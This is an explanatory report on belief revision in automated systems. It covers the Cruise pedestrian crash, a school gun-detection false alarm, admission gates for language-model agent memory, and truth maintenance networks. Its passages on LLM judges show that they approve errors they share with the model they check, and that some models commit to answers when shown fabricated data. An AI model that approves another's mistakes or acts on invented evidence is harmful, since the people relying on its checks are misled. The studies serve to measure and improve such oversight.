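On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove about 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise (2024) published a technical review of the crash by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had hired.

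Exponent concluded that the first impact may have been unavoidable. The car drove on afterwards because its software misclassified the collision. After detecting a collision, the software used tracking data from just before it to determine which side of the car had been hit. By then the woman was lying in the road, and the lidar sensors that supplied this data could detect only her raised leg, which was bent toward the next lane. The resulting track did not match her real position, so the software placed her at the side of the car when she was in front of it.

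If the car had classified the collision as frontal, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. It classified the collision as a side impact instead, so it tried to move out of traffic and stop in the outermost lane, as programmed. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the location as a place to stop. The car set off again and reached 7.7 mph.

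After the first car hit the woman, the software's classification of her became intermittent and it had trouble recognizing her as a person. Exponent ruled this out as a cause of the second movement. For collisions, the software treated everything other than a motor vehicle or large object as a vulnerable person, so a correct label would have made no difference. The second movement depended instead on the software's estimate of her position.

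The software failed by accepting a class, "side impact", on poor evidence. Stopping in a lane blocks traffic, but moving off can kill someone under the car, so the threshold for accepting a side impact should have been very high. Robot planners that keep several possible states could have given weight to the frontal impact as well. The software's confidence in its classification is not public. Koopman (2024), who studied the crash using the same documents, notes that the technical review is redacted, and parts of its description of how the software located an impact are missing.

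The software also continued to classify the collision as a side impact as new evidence came in. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not track them. The traction control reacted 3.8 seconds after the impact because she was physically resisting the car's movement. The car finally stopped because its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the vehicle. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and investigated before driving on.

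Cruise recalled the software in November 2023. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the company said the defect could make a car try to pull over after a collision when it should stay where it was.

### A missed cancellation at Kenwood High School

Armed police came to Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, even though people had corrected a gun-detection system's mistake within two minutes. On the evening of 20 October 2025, student Taki Allen was eating a bag of Doritos outside the school after football practice. Software from the security company Omnilert searches the district's camera footage for guns, and it flagged him as possibly carrying one. Matthews reported in *What is Omnilalert?* (2026) that the company's monitoring staff reviewed the image and passed it on.

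Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times. Omnilert issued the alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, the district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a school safety official from the county police had reviewed and canceled it. At 7:17, the school's principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". According to a later lawsuit, the police drew their guns on four teenagers, then handcuffed and searched them.

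The principal did not know about the cancellation, according to findings by Maryland's inspector general for education reported in The Baltimore Banner. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused to enlarge the image. The cancellation came in another text message, which the inspector general thought a person examining the picture on a phone could easily overlook. The principal noticed it only after speaking to police who had already cleared the school grounds.

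The failure was in delivering the retraction. Three people had made the right decision 11 minutes before the principal called and 17 minutes before the police arrived, but the principal was still acting on the earlier message. Under the district's procedure, principals received alerts only for information and the central safety staff decided whether to call the police, but nothing in the system prevented a principal from calling. The officers who passed the report on did not establish whether the alert was still active, although the inspector general found that ten people in the police department had received the notification.

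According to the lawsuit, the principal also sent the school's officer a screenshot of the original footage. A screenshot doesn't change when someone cancels the alert it came from. The description that reached the first officer left out even more information, mentioning neither the software nor any doubt about the weapon.

The inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees alerts in the same form, and that the district review how many people receive them. According to the report, the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand as well as to the bag, which the popular account treated as the only cause. A company spokesperson said, however, that the lighting on the bag had helped make it look like a gun.

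The four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. In the suit, they describe the events much as the district did but add that the software gave a 90 percent probability that a gun was present. That number would be a poor guide to what the police should do. Matthews reports that the inspector general found Omnilert's monitoring removed 96 percent of the objects its software flagged, and fewer than 1 percent of the alerts that then reached the district required a call to the police. If both figures describe the same period, fewer than one flagged object in 2,500 led to such a call. Some of the others were replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look, so not all of them were false detections. The figures also cover flags with any score. But real guns at schools are rare, so most alerts will be false even if the detector is quite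 accurate.

The students want a court to bar the county from using such software until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts and training staff. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them, says the required procedures would also cover communicating cancellations. No court has yet ruled on their claims.

In May 2026, a student injured in a fatal shooting at a Nashville high school in January 2025 sued Omnilert over the opposite error, alleging that its software failed to detect the gunman's handgun. Raising the alert threshold would reduce false alarms like the one at Kenwood but make misses like the one alleged in Nashville more likely. Getting the cancellation to the principal would have spared the Kenwood students without making guns harder to detect.

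## What language-model agents check before writing to memory

A car's software deletes a track after a few missed detections, but a statement in an agent's memory store stays there until something removes it. The agent may reason from it in every later session. An admission gate is a check that a statement must pass before it enters the store. Researchers have begun to measure what such checks catch.

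### The default is to store everything

In the simplest design, a language model extracts short statements from a conversation, a document or a tool's output, and the program stores all of them. Some systems are more selective. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that MemGPT and MemoryBank rank memories by qualities such as recency and importance, while A-mem and mem0 let a language model decide what to keep. The paper notes that neither approach deals explicitly with made-up statements.

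Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MemGuard*, traced wrong answers to their origins using LoCoMo, a collection of long conversations for testing memory. When an agent answered a question that the conversation gave no basis for answering, the fault arose at writing in 97.7 percent of cases, when something unsupported or too general entered the store. When the conversation did contain the answer but the agent got it wrong, 63.8 percent of errors arose at retrieval, when the agent missed a memory it had or ranked it too low. A perfect check before writing could therefore prevent most of the baseless answers but would leave many of the other errors. The researchers assigned each error to the earliest stage that failed, so an error with faults at both stages counts as a writing error.

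In one example, a user mentions that a friend took ibuprofen for a headache and felt better. The system stores "Ibuprofen is effective for headaches" and omits a warning for people with asthma. *HaluMem* (2025), a benchmark that tests extraction, updating and question answering separately, found persistent accuracy problems in existing memory systems.

### Why usefulness scores miss false statements

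Zhang, Jiang and colleagues built a gate of their own, A-MAC, which gives each candidate statement m a score

S(m) = w₁U + w₂C + w₃N + w₄R + w₅T

and stores it if the score reaches a learned threshold, 0.55 in their tests. U is a language model's rating of how useful the statement will be, and T is higher for lasting information, such as preferences, than for passing moods. N, for novelty, is 1 minus the similarity to the closest stored memory. R, for recency, halves about every 69 hours. C, for confidence, measures how many of the statement's words appear in the same order in the conversation.

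Suppose the customer writes "I bought the kettle on 11 May" and the extractor records "I bought the kettle on 17 May". The false statement is as useful, lasting and recent as the true one. It may even score higher on novelty, because if the store already holds the true date, a repeat of that date scores 0 and the false date scores slightly more. The false statement scores lower only on C, where it gets 0.86 instead of 1 because six of its seven words match in order. If the five weights were equal, that would lower its total by 0.03.

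Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, raise the same objection, using the example of a graduation year changed from 2012 to 2015. They describe A-MAC as if it scored only usefulness, leaving out its confidence term. But in A-MAC's own tests, that term made little difference to F1, a combined measure of precision and recall. Removing it lowered F1 from 0.583 to 0.568, while removing T lowered it to 0.476. The tests mainly rewarded keeping memories that later tasks would need, so they don't show how many false statements the confidence term stopped.

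### Asking whether the source supports the statement

ConsistencyGate, the gate that Zhang and Li propose, scores support instead of usefulness. It gives a language model the candidate statement and its source and asks how strongly the source supports the statement. The model answers with a number from 0 (unsupported or contradicted) through 0.5 (partly supported) to 1 (fully supported), and the prompt forbids outside knowledge. The gate repeats the question K times, averages the scores

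p̂ = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

and stores the statement if the average is at least 0.7. Zhang and Li recommend K = 5. Scores of 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 average 0.8, so the statement enters the store. Scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 average 0.6, so it doesn't.

They tested the gate on short synthetic texts and on two sets of real conversations, LoCoMo and Multi-Session Chat. For each true statement they made a false one, usually by changing a single detail, so half of all candidates were false. They measured contamination as the share of stored statements that are false, which is 50 percent with no gate. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report for Qwen2.5-32B.

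| Test | True statements admitted | False statements admitted | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic texts | 1,000 of 1,000 | about 12 of 1,000 | 1.2% |
| LoCoMo | 29 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 34.1% |
| Multi-Session Chat | 38 of 41 | 22 of 41 | 36.7% |

The two conversation sets have similar contamination, but the gate admitted only 58% of the true statements in LoCoMo, compared with 93% in Multi-Session Chat. In Multi-Session Chat, it also admitted more than half of the false statements.

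Probably far fewer than half of a real extractor's candidates would be false. If one in 20 were false and the gate performed as it did on LoCoMo, contamination would fall from 5 percent to about 2.7 percent, but the agent would lose 42 percent of its true statements. For many assistants, that loss would outweigh the drop in contamination.

### Why real conversations are harder

The synthetic test was easy in several ways. Its five source texts were a few sentences long and stated every fact outright. Some false statements had wording that revealed they were false, such as the ending "which is incorrect". The researchers also gave the candidates directly to the gate, without an extraction step that could garble them. They treat the 1.2 percent as an upper bound on performance, not as a forecast for working systems.

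A LoCoMo conversation has 400 to 700 turns, and its facts are often implied or spread over several turns. The gate retrieves some stored memories and checks whether they explicitly support a new statement. It gave a score of 0 to the true statement that Calvin went to a car show with his dad, because the related memory was a longer sentence about something else. The gate admitted more of the true statements from Multi-Session Chat because speakers there state facts about themselves directly.

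False statements passed when they were compatible with what the store already held. "Melanie is into pottery" scored 1 because pottery was among her stored hobbies. A statement that Jon and Gina attended a dance class together also scored 1 because the store had an entry for Gina's class. The researchers had falsified the date, but the extracted sentence no longer included it. Some admitted statements counted as false may therefore be harmless, so the true contamination may be somewhat lower than reported.

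The test also favored the gate because the researchers put the correct facts into memory first, so a false statement usually contradicted a true one already stored. Memory would contain no such entry for a new customer's purchase date.

Asking for ten scores instead of one improved precision on the synthetic texts by at most about one percentage point. Using a better model helped more. With Llama-3.3-70B, contamination on LoCoMo was 19.0 percent, and the gate admitted 68 percent of the true statements.

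### Matching the words of the source

A gate on memory writes can also work without a model's judgment. *MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) requires the extractor to cite a passage for each value it proposes. A program then checks that the passage occurs in the source and that every word of the value appears in the passage in the same order.

In a test, this rule accepted all 60 supported values and rejected all 179 corrupted ones, which were made by inserting a negation, reordering words or substituting a word from outside the source. A gate that used a Qwen model wrongly accepted 72 of the corrupted values, and one that required only 60 percent of the words to match accepted all 179.

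The researchers chose corruptions that violate the rule, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. The rule catches an added "not" but can miss a dropped one. If the passage reads "not eligible" and the extractor proposes "eligible", the value passes because all its words appear in the passage in order. Cui and colleagues state that their test establishes consistency with the cited source, not truth. For the receipt, the only text to compare against would be the vision model's own transcription. If that reads "17 May", the rule will accept 17 May even if the receipt shows a different date.

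### Does another model's approval add evidence?

The refund agent might send its reading to a "receipt expert", another language model that the agent calls as a tool. The expert replies that 17 May is correct, and the agent files the reply with its other tool results, next to database lookups. In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that this reply does not make the date more credible. They call this semantic laundering, because a weakly supported claim looks like an observation after it passes through a trusted interface.

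In their account, the support for a claim consists of the observations behind it and the validated rules that lead from those observations to the claim. A step strengthens the claim only if it adds an observation or a validated rule. They then make three assumptions about common agent designs:

- The system treats agent outputs and tool outputs as the same type of statement.
- It accepts every tool result as an observation.
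- Statements that a model generates can affect how firmly the system asserts other statements.

Under these assumptions, one model's claim can be accepted as fact based on another model's claim, with no observation at any step. They argue that a stronger expert would not help, since it would still be generating claims.

The proposed remedy is to label tools by what they do. A database query or a sensor observes the world. A calculation, such as counting the days between two dates, transforms observations. A language model generates claims, which the system should never record as observations. This is good advice for the refund agent, whose records should distinguish the expert's reply from the till record.

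The argument is too strong if it means that a second model's approval is worthless. Romanchuk and Bondar report no experiments, and ConsistencyGate is a counterexample because it passed true statements more often than false ones, even though it adds no observation and often uses the same model that extracted the statement. Romanchuk and Bondar's categories also fit the receipt badly. The vision model generates claims, so its reading could never count as an observation, but the photograph is the system's only view of the receipt and something has to read it.

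Probability gives a more useful test. An approval is evidence if it is more likely when the claim is right than when it is wrong:

odds after approval = odds before × P(approval | right) / P(approval | wrong)

Assuming the account match is correct, the shop can skip the till check only if the expert's approval raises the odds of 17 May from 11.5 to 1 to about 66 to 1 (the earlier threshold of 0.985). The expert must therefore be at least 5.7 times as likely to approve a right reading as a wrong one. An expert that approves 95 percent of right readings and 10 percent of wrong ones meets that standard and raises the probability to 0.991. If it approved half of the wrong readings instead, its approval would raise the probability only to 0.956, and the shop should still check.

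By this measure, the factor for ConsistencyGate's approval with Qwen2.5-32B was about 83 on the synthetic texts but only 1.9 on LoCoMo and 1.7 on Multi-Session Chat. With Llama-3.3-70B, it was about 4.3 on LoCoMo.

### When two models make the same mistake

A second model's check should be judged by how often it approves the first model's mistakes, and that rate can be high. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models acting as judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. The effect was strongest between models from the same provider. The study recommends measuring error rates for each pair of models against known answers.

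Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the overlap in a panel of ten judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, and the panel carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for n equally correlated sources gives the same result:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

For two judges, the formula gives about 1.65 effective votes, so the second judge adds roughly two thirds of what an independent one would. The total never exceeds 1/0.21, or about 4.8, no matter how many judges the panel has. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a worse case, in which the best single judge outperformed the whole panel because the weaker judges' redundant votes diluted its own.

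A check against a separate source avoids much of this problem. *JuryProbe* (2026) studies judges that assess facts without a reference and wrongly accept the same corrupted ones. When the risk of a shared mistake is high, it checks the panel's approval against evidence. The shop can similarly look up the till record, which doesn't depend on how legible the photograph is. A second model's reading can also help when a system combines it with other kinds of evidence, as Jin and colleagues did for invoices.

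### Evidence that only looks convincing

A gate run by a language model may also respond to how evidence looks. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 models questions that nobody could reliably answer in advance, such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. Each model could search the web, decline or give a probability, and any probability counted as a commitment. The models committed 6.5 percent of the time when given only the question, 14.8 percent when also given two past prices, and 54.0 percent when given a full panel of market indicators.

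All of those panels contained real data. A separate experiment tested invented data, using figures from other dates that were consistent with one another.

| What the model saw | Commitment |
|---|---|
| A short panel of real data | 24.5% |
| A full panel of real data | 37.6% |
| A full panel of invented data | 36.8% |

The fuller panel raised commitment by an average of 12 or 13 percentage points, whether or not its numbers were true, but the effect varied widely between models. The three Claude models committed 1.4 percent of the time with the short panel and 40.3 percent with either full panel. Three other models committed almost every time with every panel, and four never did, although one of those four mostly produced output that the scoring program couldn't read.

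"Commitment" is a strong word for most of these answers. When Aggarwal counted only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50 percent, the figure fell from 54.0 percent to 7.5 percent. A model that puts the chance of a rise at 52 percent has hardly been persuaded. The experiment shows that a professional-looking display makes some models more willing to answer, but it is much weaker evidence that the display makes them confident.

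In Aggarwal's tests on forecasts, an instruction to decide first whether the question could be answered cut commitment from 54.0 to 10.2 percent, while an instruction of the same length that only asked for thoroughness cut it to 47.6 percent. An admission gate could similarly check whether a photograph of a receipt is sharp enough to tell a 1 from a 7 before asking which date it shows. Aggarwal didn't test memory, so this check would still need to be tried on receipts.

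The answer format may also matter. Aggarwal trained a small model to decline unanswerable questions, and it did so reliably when the format left room for reasoning. Without that room, it declined them inconsistently, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell from at least 89 percent to between 46 and 78 percent. ConsistencyGate's prompt also leaves no room for reasoning, since it calls for only a single number.

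### Rules that require new evidence

Two recent designs decide whether to accept a claim based on where its evidence came from rather than on the model's impression of it. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) gives every stored item a role. An observed event comes from a sensor or similar device, and an attributed report comes from an authenticated message. Other roles cover calculations, interpretations, unverified retrievals, hypotheses and what a model produces from its training alone. An item that rests on anything unverified can never become an observed event or an attributed report, however often the agent stores, summarizes or retrieves it. Promoting an item to another role creates a new record linked to the old one.

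Under these rules, the reading of 17 May would remain an interpretation. A signed message from the customer would support "the customer says she bought it on 17 May" but not "the customer bought it on 17 May".

He and Yu also count two items as independent only if they have no original source in common, which the program checks by tracing each item back to its sources. The customer summary, the "eligible" decision and the expert's reply all lead back to one photograph, so they count as one source. This is stricter than counting records, but separate sources can still share an error. For example, two photographs of a faded receipt count as separate sources even though both are missing the same text.

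In 24 hand-written test cases, the typed rules blocked all 19 unsafe statements and let through all five legitimate ones. A rule that checked only source labels let through 18 of the 19 unsafe statements, partly because labels don't show when several records have the same origin. The program received the cases already structured, so the results show that it follows its rules but don't show whether an agent could sort ordinary language into the right roles.

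Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, apply a similar demand to general rules about how an environment works. A hypothesis has the form "if condition C holds and the agent does A, then Y happens". The agent may rely on it only when its supporting evidence covers enough separate episodes, enough different objects (which the paper calls bindings) and enough independent tests:

N_episodes ≥ τ₁, N_bindings ≥ τ₂ and N_tests ≥ τ₃

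A rule that carries over between episodes needs support from at least two objects in at least two episodes, so the event that suggested the rule can't establish it alone. Successes that the agent achieved by following the rule don't count as new support, because counting them would be circular. In a simulated household, the agent formed a rule about cooling things in a fridge when it was handling bread, confirmed it on lettuce two episodes later, and then used it on a mug. If counterexamples leave a rule with too little support, the agent stops relying on it but keeps the evidence.

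On 134 household tasks, the agent succeeded 66 percent of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 43 percent for a version that could not use learned rules. In a game where the key that opens a door changed without notice, it dropped the old rule and learned the new one. These comparisons test the whole system, so they don't isolate the effect of the thresholds. Strict thresholds can also keep out useful rules. In the door game, when the agent could not run its own experiments, the most important rules never gathered enough support and the advantage disappeared.

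EvoBelief's test suits claims that come up again. The refund system could use it for the claim that the vision model reads 11 as 17 on faded paper, which the shop can test on other receipts. But the customer bought the kettle once, so no later episode will test the date. Further support for it has to come from another record of the sale.

Some false statements will pass any gate, so later steps need a record of what kind of check each statement passed. *MemGuard* (2026), a different system from the one by Ha and colleagues, stores the verifier's label, its confidence and the time of the check with each memory. The agent takes that verdict into account when it later retrieves, merges or archives the memory. With such a record, a fraud investigator could see that a model had approved the date 17 May and that nobody had looked at the till.

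## Recording the reasons for each belief

If the system accepts a date that turns out to be wrong, someone has to find every conclusion it drew from that date, such as an eligibility decision or a customer summary. A record of how the system checked the date doesn't list those conclusions. Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system records which beliefs each conclusion depends on, and uses those links to work out which beliefs still have support.

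A truth maintenance system works alongside a separate program, the inference engine, which does the reasoning. When the inference engine concludes "eligible", it passes on that conclusion and the statements it used. The truth maintenance system doesn't interpret any of these statements. Temple University's lecture notes, *Problem Solving and Truth Maintenance Systems*, explain that such a system treats a statement and its negation as unrelated until the inference engine records that they conflict.

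### Nodes, justifications and labels

Each statement has a node, and each recorded reason for it is a justification. A justification has an in-list, which holds the statements it needs, and an out-list, which holds the statements that would defeat it. Every node carries the label IN if the system currently accepts the statement and OUT if it doesn't. Two rules connect the labels:

- A justification is valid when every node on its in-list is IN and every node on its out-list is OUT.
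- A node is IN when it has at least one valid justification, and OUT otherwise.

A premise has a justification whose in-list and out-list are both empty, so the justification is always valid. An assumption is a node that is IN because of a justification with at least one node on its out-list, so new information can defeat it.

A node is OUT when the system has no reason to believe it, which doesn't mean it is false. If the system has no reason to believe either that the customer bought the kettle on 17 May or that she didn't, both nodes are OUT.

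Leaving aside the match with the customer's account, the refund needs these justifications:

| Node | In-list | Out-list |
|---|---|---|
| The model read 17 May | (empty) | (empty) |
| Bought 17 May | The model read 17 May | The photograph is too blurred; there is better evidence of another date |
| Eligible | Bought 17 May; claimed on 12 June; 30-day limit | (empty) |
| Customer summary | Bought 17 May; eligible | (empty) |

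The claim date and the 30-day limit are premises. Nobody has questioned the photograph yet and no other date has turned up, so both nodes on the out-list are OUT and everything in the table is IN.

### Withdrawing the date

Suppose an employee looks at the photograph and records that it is too blurred to read. That node goes IN, which defeats the only justification for "bought 17 May". The system then relabels the network:

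1. Starting from the changed node, it finds every node whose current label depends on it, directly or through other nodes, and removes those labels.
2. It looks for an unlabeled node that it can settle using labeled nodes alone. The node goes IN if one of its justifications is valid and OUT if all of them fail. The system repeats this step until it can settle no more nodes.
3. Any nodes left over depend on one another in a loop. The system labels them all OUT if the rules allow it. Otherwise, it looks for another labeling in which no node supports itself.

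Step 1 removes the labels from "bought 17 May", "eligible" and the customer summary. In step 2, the date goes OUT because its only justification has failed. "Eligible" depends on the date, so it also goes OUT, and then so does the summary. Step 3 changes nothing. The reading stays IN because the model did read 17 May.

The system deletes nothing, so if the employee finds a sharper copy of the photograph and takes back her judgment, all three nodes return to IN and the inference engine doesn't have to count the days again.

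"The shop paid the refund" should be a premise with its own evidence, such as the payment record, so it stays IN throughout.

Step 1 has to find the nodes that depend indirectly on the changed one, as well as those that depend on it directly. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Dong and Huang, 2026) tested this on 64 retractions in medical and financial case files for which the correct dependencies were known. A search limited to direct dependencies found exactly the right set of affected conclusions in 13 cases, while a search along the whole chain found it in all 64.

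### When another reason remains

Suppose the customer also sent a bank statement showing that her payment to the shop appeared on 18 May. Card payments normally appear within three days, so the inference engine concludes that she bought the kettle on 15 May or later. The 30-day limit covers purchases from 13 May onward. "Eligible" therefore has a second justification that doesn't depend on the exact purchase date.

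When the employee rejects the photograph, the system removes the label from "eligible" as before. In step 2, it finds that the justification from the bank statement is still valid and labels the node IN again.

| Node | Before the employee's judgment, with the bank statement | After, with no bank statement | After, with the bank statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought 17 May | IN | OUT | OUT |
| Bought 15 May or later | IN | OUT | IN |
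| Eligible | IN | OUT | IN |
| Customer summary | IN | OUT | OUT |

Even with the bank statement, the summary goes OUT because it gives the purchase date as 17 May. If the system stored each sentence of the summary as its own node, it could withdraw the sentence about the date and keep the one about eligibility.

Language models often get this kind of case wrong when they reason without such a network. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten open-weight models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, to choose the candidate with priority, or the highest scorer if no candidate had priority. The models always chose correctly at first. The researchers then withdrew the chosen candidate's priority. When another candidate had the highest score, the models switched correctly 93.1 percent of the time. When the original candidate had the highest score, and so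 was still the right choice, they kept it only 46.7 percent of the time.

Writing a brief explanation before answering raised accuracy from 46.7 percent to 74.5 percent. Some of the remaining errors came from treating the candidate who had lost priority as if she had left the contest. The same weakness at keeping a justified answer appeared in two tests of logical inference, but not in a test of tracking changes over time. Larger models may do better.

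### Reasons that run in a circle

Suppose the system stores each sentence of the summary separately, and "the customer is eligible" is based on the eligibility decision. A month later, the agent reads that sentence in the file and records it as a new reason for "eligible". There is no bank statement this time, and the employee then rejects the photograph.

The two labeling rules would allow both the decision and the sentence to stay IN, because each is a valid reason for the other. Doyle ruled this out by requiring well-founded support, which means that the IN nodes can be ordered so that each has a valid justification whose in-list contains only earlier nodes. Premises can come first, but the decision and the sentence would each have to come before the other. Step 2 therefore leaves both unsettled, and step 3 labels them OUT.

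This protection is useful for agents that reread their own notes. Without it, an agent could keep accepting a conclusion that the evidence no longer supports, only because it had written the conclusion down and found it again.

Other loops have no acceptable labels. Suppose a designer writes a rule that a claim needs a check unless it has been checked. A second rule counts every claim that needs a check as checked, because an automatic checker always runs. If "needs a check" is IN, "checked" is also IN, which invalidates the reason for "needs a check". If "needs a check" is OUT, "checked" is also OUT, and "needs a check" has a valid reason again. A simple relabeling program would switch between these states forever, so a practical one has to detect the loop and report it. The designer could fix the rules by adding times, since a claim that needed a check at noon may have been checked by one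 o'clock.

### Tracing a contradiction to its source

The network can also hold beliefs that conflict. Return to the case with the bank statement, and suppose an employee now finds the till record dated 11 May. Two assumptions are then IN:

- "Bought 11 May" rests on the till record and would be defeated by "the till record belongs to another sale".
- "Bought 15 May or later" rests on the bank statement and would be defeated by "the payment took more than three days to appear".

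A purchase can't have both dates, so the inference engine creates a contradiction node with both statements on its in-list. When that node goes IN, the system starts dependency-directed backtracking, a search for the assumptions behind the conflict.

The system follows the valid justifications back from the contradiction until it reaches assumptions, here the two dates. It records them as a nogood, a set of assumptions that can't all be true, and picks one to withdraw. Suppose it picks "bought 15 May or later". It gives "the payment took more than three days to appear" a justification whose in-list contains the nogood and "bought 11 May". That node goes IN, which makes the later date go OUT. The contradiction then goes OUT, and so does "eligible", which has lost its last support. If any contradiction remained, the system would repeat the search.

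The system withdraws the assumption by adding a justification, so it can undo the withdrawal. If the till record turns out to belong to another customer, "bought 11 May" goes OUT. The recorded reason for thinking the payment was slow then no longer holds, and both "bought 15 May or later" and "eligible" come back IN.

Chronological backtracking, a simpler method, undoes the most recent choice first. If the system had made ten unrelated yes-or-no assumptions since accepting the bank statement, it might try all 1,024 combinations before reconsidering the payment date. Dependency-directed backtracking skips those assumptions because no justification connects them to the contradiction.

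The basic procedure doesn't determine which of the two assumptions is more likely to be wrong. It could have kept "bought 11 May" and accepted, without any check, that the till record belonged to another sale. "Eligible" would then have stayed IN. Both outcomes are consistent, and at least one is wrong. A truth maintenance system keeps beliefs consistent with their recorded reasons, but it doesn't test whether the beliefs are true.

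### What the labels leave out

The labels describe only one set of beliefs at a time. If the system accepts 17 May unless it accepts 11 May, and 11 May unless it accepts 17 May, there are two correct ways to label the network. Doyle's system picks one and has to relabel the network to examine the other, whereas de Kleer's assumption-based system keeps both available.

The labels also don't show how strongly a belief is supported. A date that the vision model read with probability 0.92 gets the same IN as one it read with probability 0.999, and a node with two good reasons gets the same IN as a node with one weak reason. If the bank statement alone gives the purchase a 0.85 probability of qualifying, "Eligible" stays IN after the employee rejects the photograph, even though 0.85 is below the 0.909 needed to justify paying. The shop can store a probability beside each node, but it needs a separate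 calculation to update that probability when a justification fails.

The most serious limit for systems built on language models is that the justifications must be complete. If the inference engine leaves "bought 17 May" off the in-list for "eligible", the decision will stay IN after the date goes OUT. If it fails to record the bank statement as a second reason, the decision will go OUT when it should stay IN.

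Doyle's design suited inference engines that followed explicit rules and could list which statements each rule had used. A language model has to report its own reasons, and that report may be wrong. He et al. asked GPT-4o to extract the dependencies from a conversation in which engineers tracked down a software failure. Every dependency it extracted was real, but it found only three of seven. When the researchers supplied the correct dependencies instead, their program correctly made all 12 decisions about which hypotheses a retraction affected. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), which applies truth maintenance to agent memory, also relies on a model to extract justifications from dialogue.

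In *Keep Your Receipts*, Choudhary (2026) tested the reasons that Claude Sonnet recorded while turning 300 abstracts about cancer into a network of linked facts. For each item, the model listed alternative sets of source statements, each supposedly sufficient on its own. Choudhary then removed some of the sources and asked the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion from what remained. In one test, Choudhary removed 61 papers that had actually been retracted, and in another, every statement that used one unsound relation.

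| Type of item | Recorded reasons correct after removing papers | Recorded reasons correct after removing a relation |
|---|---|---|
| Merges of two names for the same thing | 13 of 19 | 22 of 26 |
| Summaries, with one list of reasons each | 2 of 6 | 8 of 22 |
| Summaries, with reasons for each sentence | 61 of 61 | 106 of 121 |

These counts are calculated from the published percentages and leave out cases where the five answers were too mixed to give a verdict. The last row counts sentences instead of whole summaries.

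With one list of reasons per summary, every error was a summary kept after the model no longer supported it. Evidence for one sentence was enough to keep the whole summary, even if the other sentences had lost their evidence. Asking for reasons for each sentence largely solved this, and would also help with the customer summary. The test shows whether the model would draw the conclusion again, but not whether the remaining papers support it, because the model might be relying on its own background knowledge.

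The model has to record its reasons when it reaches a conclusion, because rebuilding everything later without the withdrawn sources would not reliably recover missing reasons. When Choudhary built the network twice from the same 300 abstracts, the two versions differed in 29,475 items. Leaving out the retracted papers changed only 6,248, so random variation would hide most of their effect.

### A large gain in a simulated mine

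Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, measured the value of one additional piece of recorded history. In their simulated mining settlement, saboteurs cut the supports of the mine's working walls at night, and the walls collapsed days later. The simulation then used a fixed set of rules to determine who or what was to blame. The experiment used no language model.

The rules required examiners to inspect a collapsed wall closely only if the collapse was a surprise. Sabotage often triggered an alarm before the wall fell. The stored belief recorded the alarm but not the healthier reading it had replaced, so an alarm from the previous night looked the same as one that had lasted for weeks. Examiners therefore treated the collapse as expected, skipped the close inspection, missed the tool marks and often blamed an innocent person.

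The researchers changed the system so that each belief was stored with the reading it had replaced, and a sudden alarm led to a close examination. They compared the two versions in 11 pairs of runs, with 107 verdicts on sabotaged walls from each.

| Version | Correct | Unexplained | Innocent person blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier reading discarded | 35 (32.7%) | 28 (26.2%) | 44 (41.1%) |
| Earlier reading kept | 75 (70.1%) | 28 (26.2%) | 4 (3.7%) |

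The number of unexplained collapses didn't change, so the improvement didn't come from giving fewer verdicts. Six of the 11 pairs improved, and none got worse.

Keeping the earlier reading helped because it led examiners to physical evidence. In a further experiment, the researchers kept the new rule but made the tool marks unreadable, which left nothing better to check the inhabitants' beliefs against. The system then blamed an innocent person in 60 of 102 cases, even though the beliefs had a recorded history. When it couldn't consult the beliefs at all, it blamed nobody and left all 102 collapses unexplained.

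### A small gain in conversations

He et al. tested a system that tracks the reasons for claims made in conversations. A language model sorts each turn into one of eight types, such as an observation, a hypothesis or a revision. A separate program records which claims depend on which others and flags those that lose their support.

The first version of their paper, from May 2026, reports accuracy of 89.7 percent (70 correct answers) on 78 questions about facts that had changed during a conversation, compared with 88.5 percent (69 correct) for a language model alone. On 15 questions written to test whether a system would rely on a withdrawn premise, the scores were 100 percent (15 correct) and 93.3 percent (14 correct). Neither one-question difference is strong evidence of a benefit.

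The two studies most likely got different results because their systems had different information available without the extra record. In the mine, the new alarm had overwritten the old reading, so without the record the rules could not detect that the alarm was sudden. In the conversations, the correction was still in the text, so the language model could read it and give the newer answer. The mine experiment also counted only sabotaged walls, where an overnight change was likely to matter.

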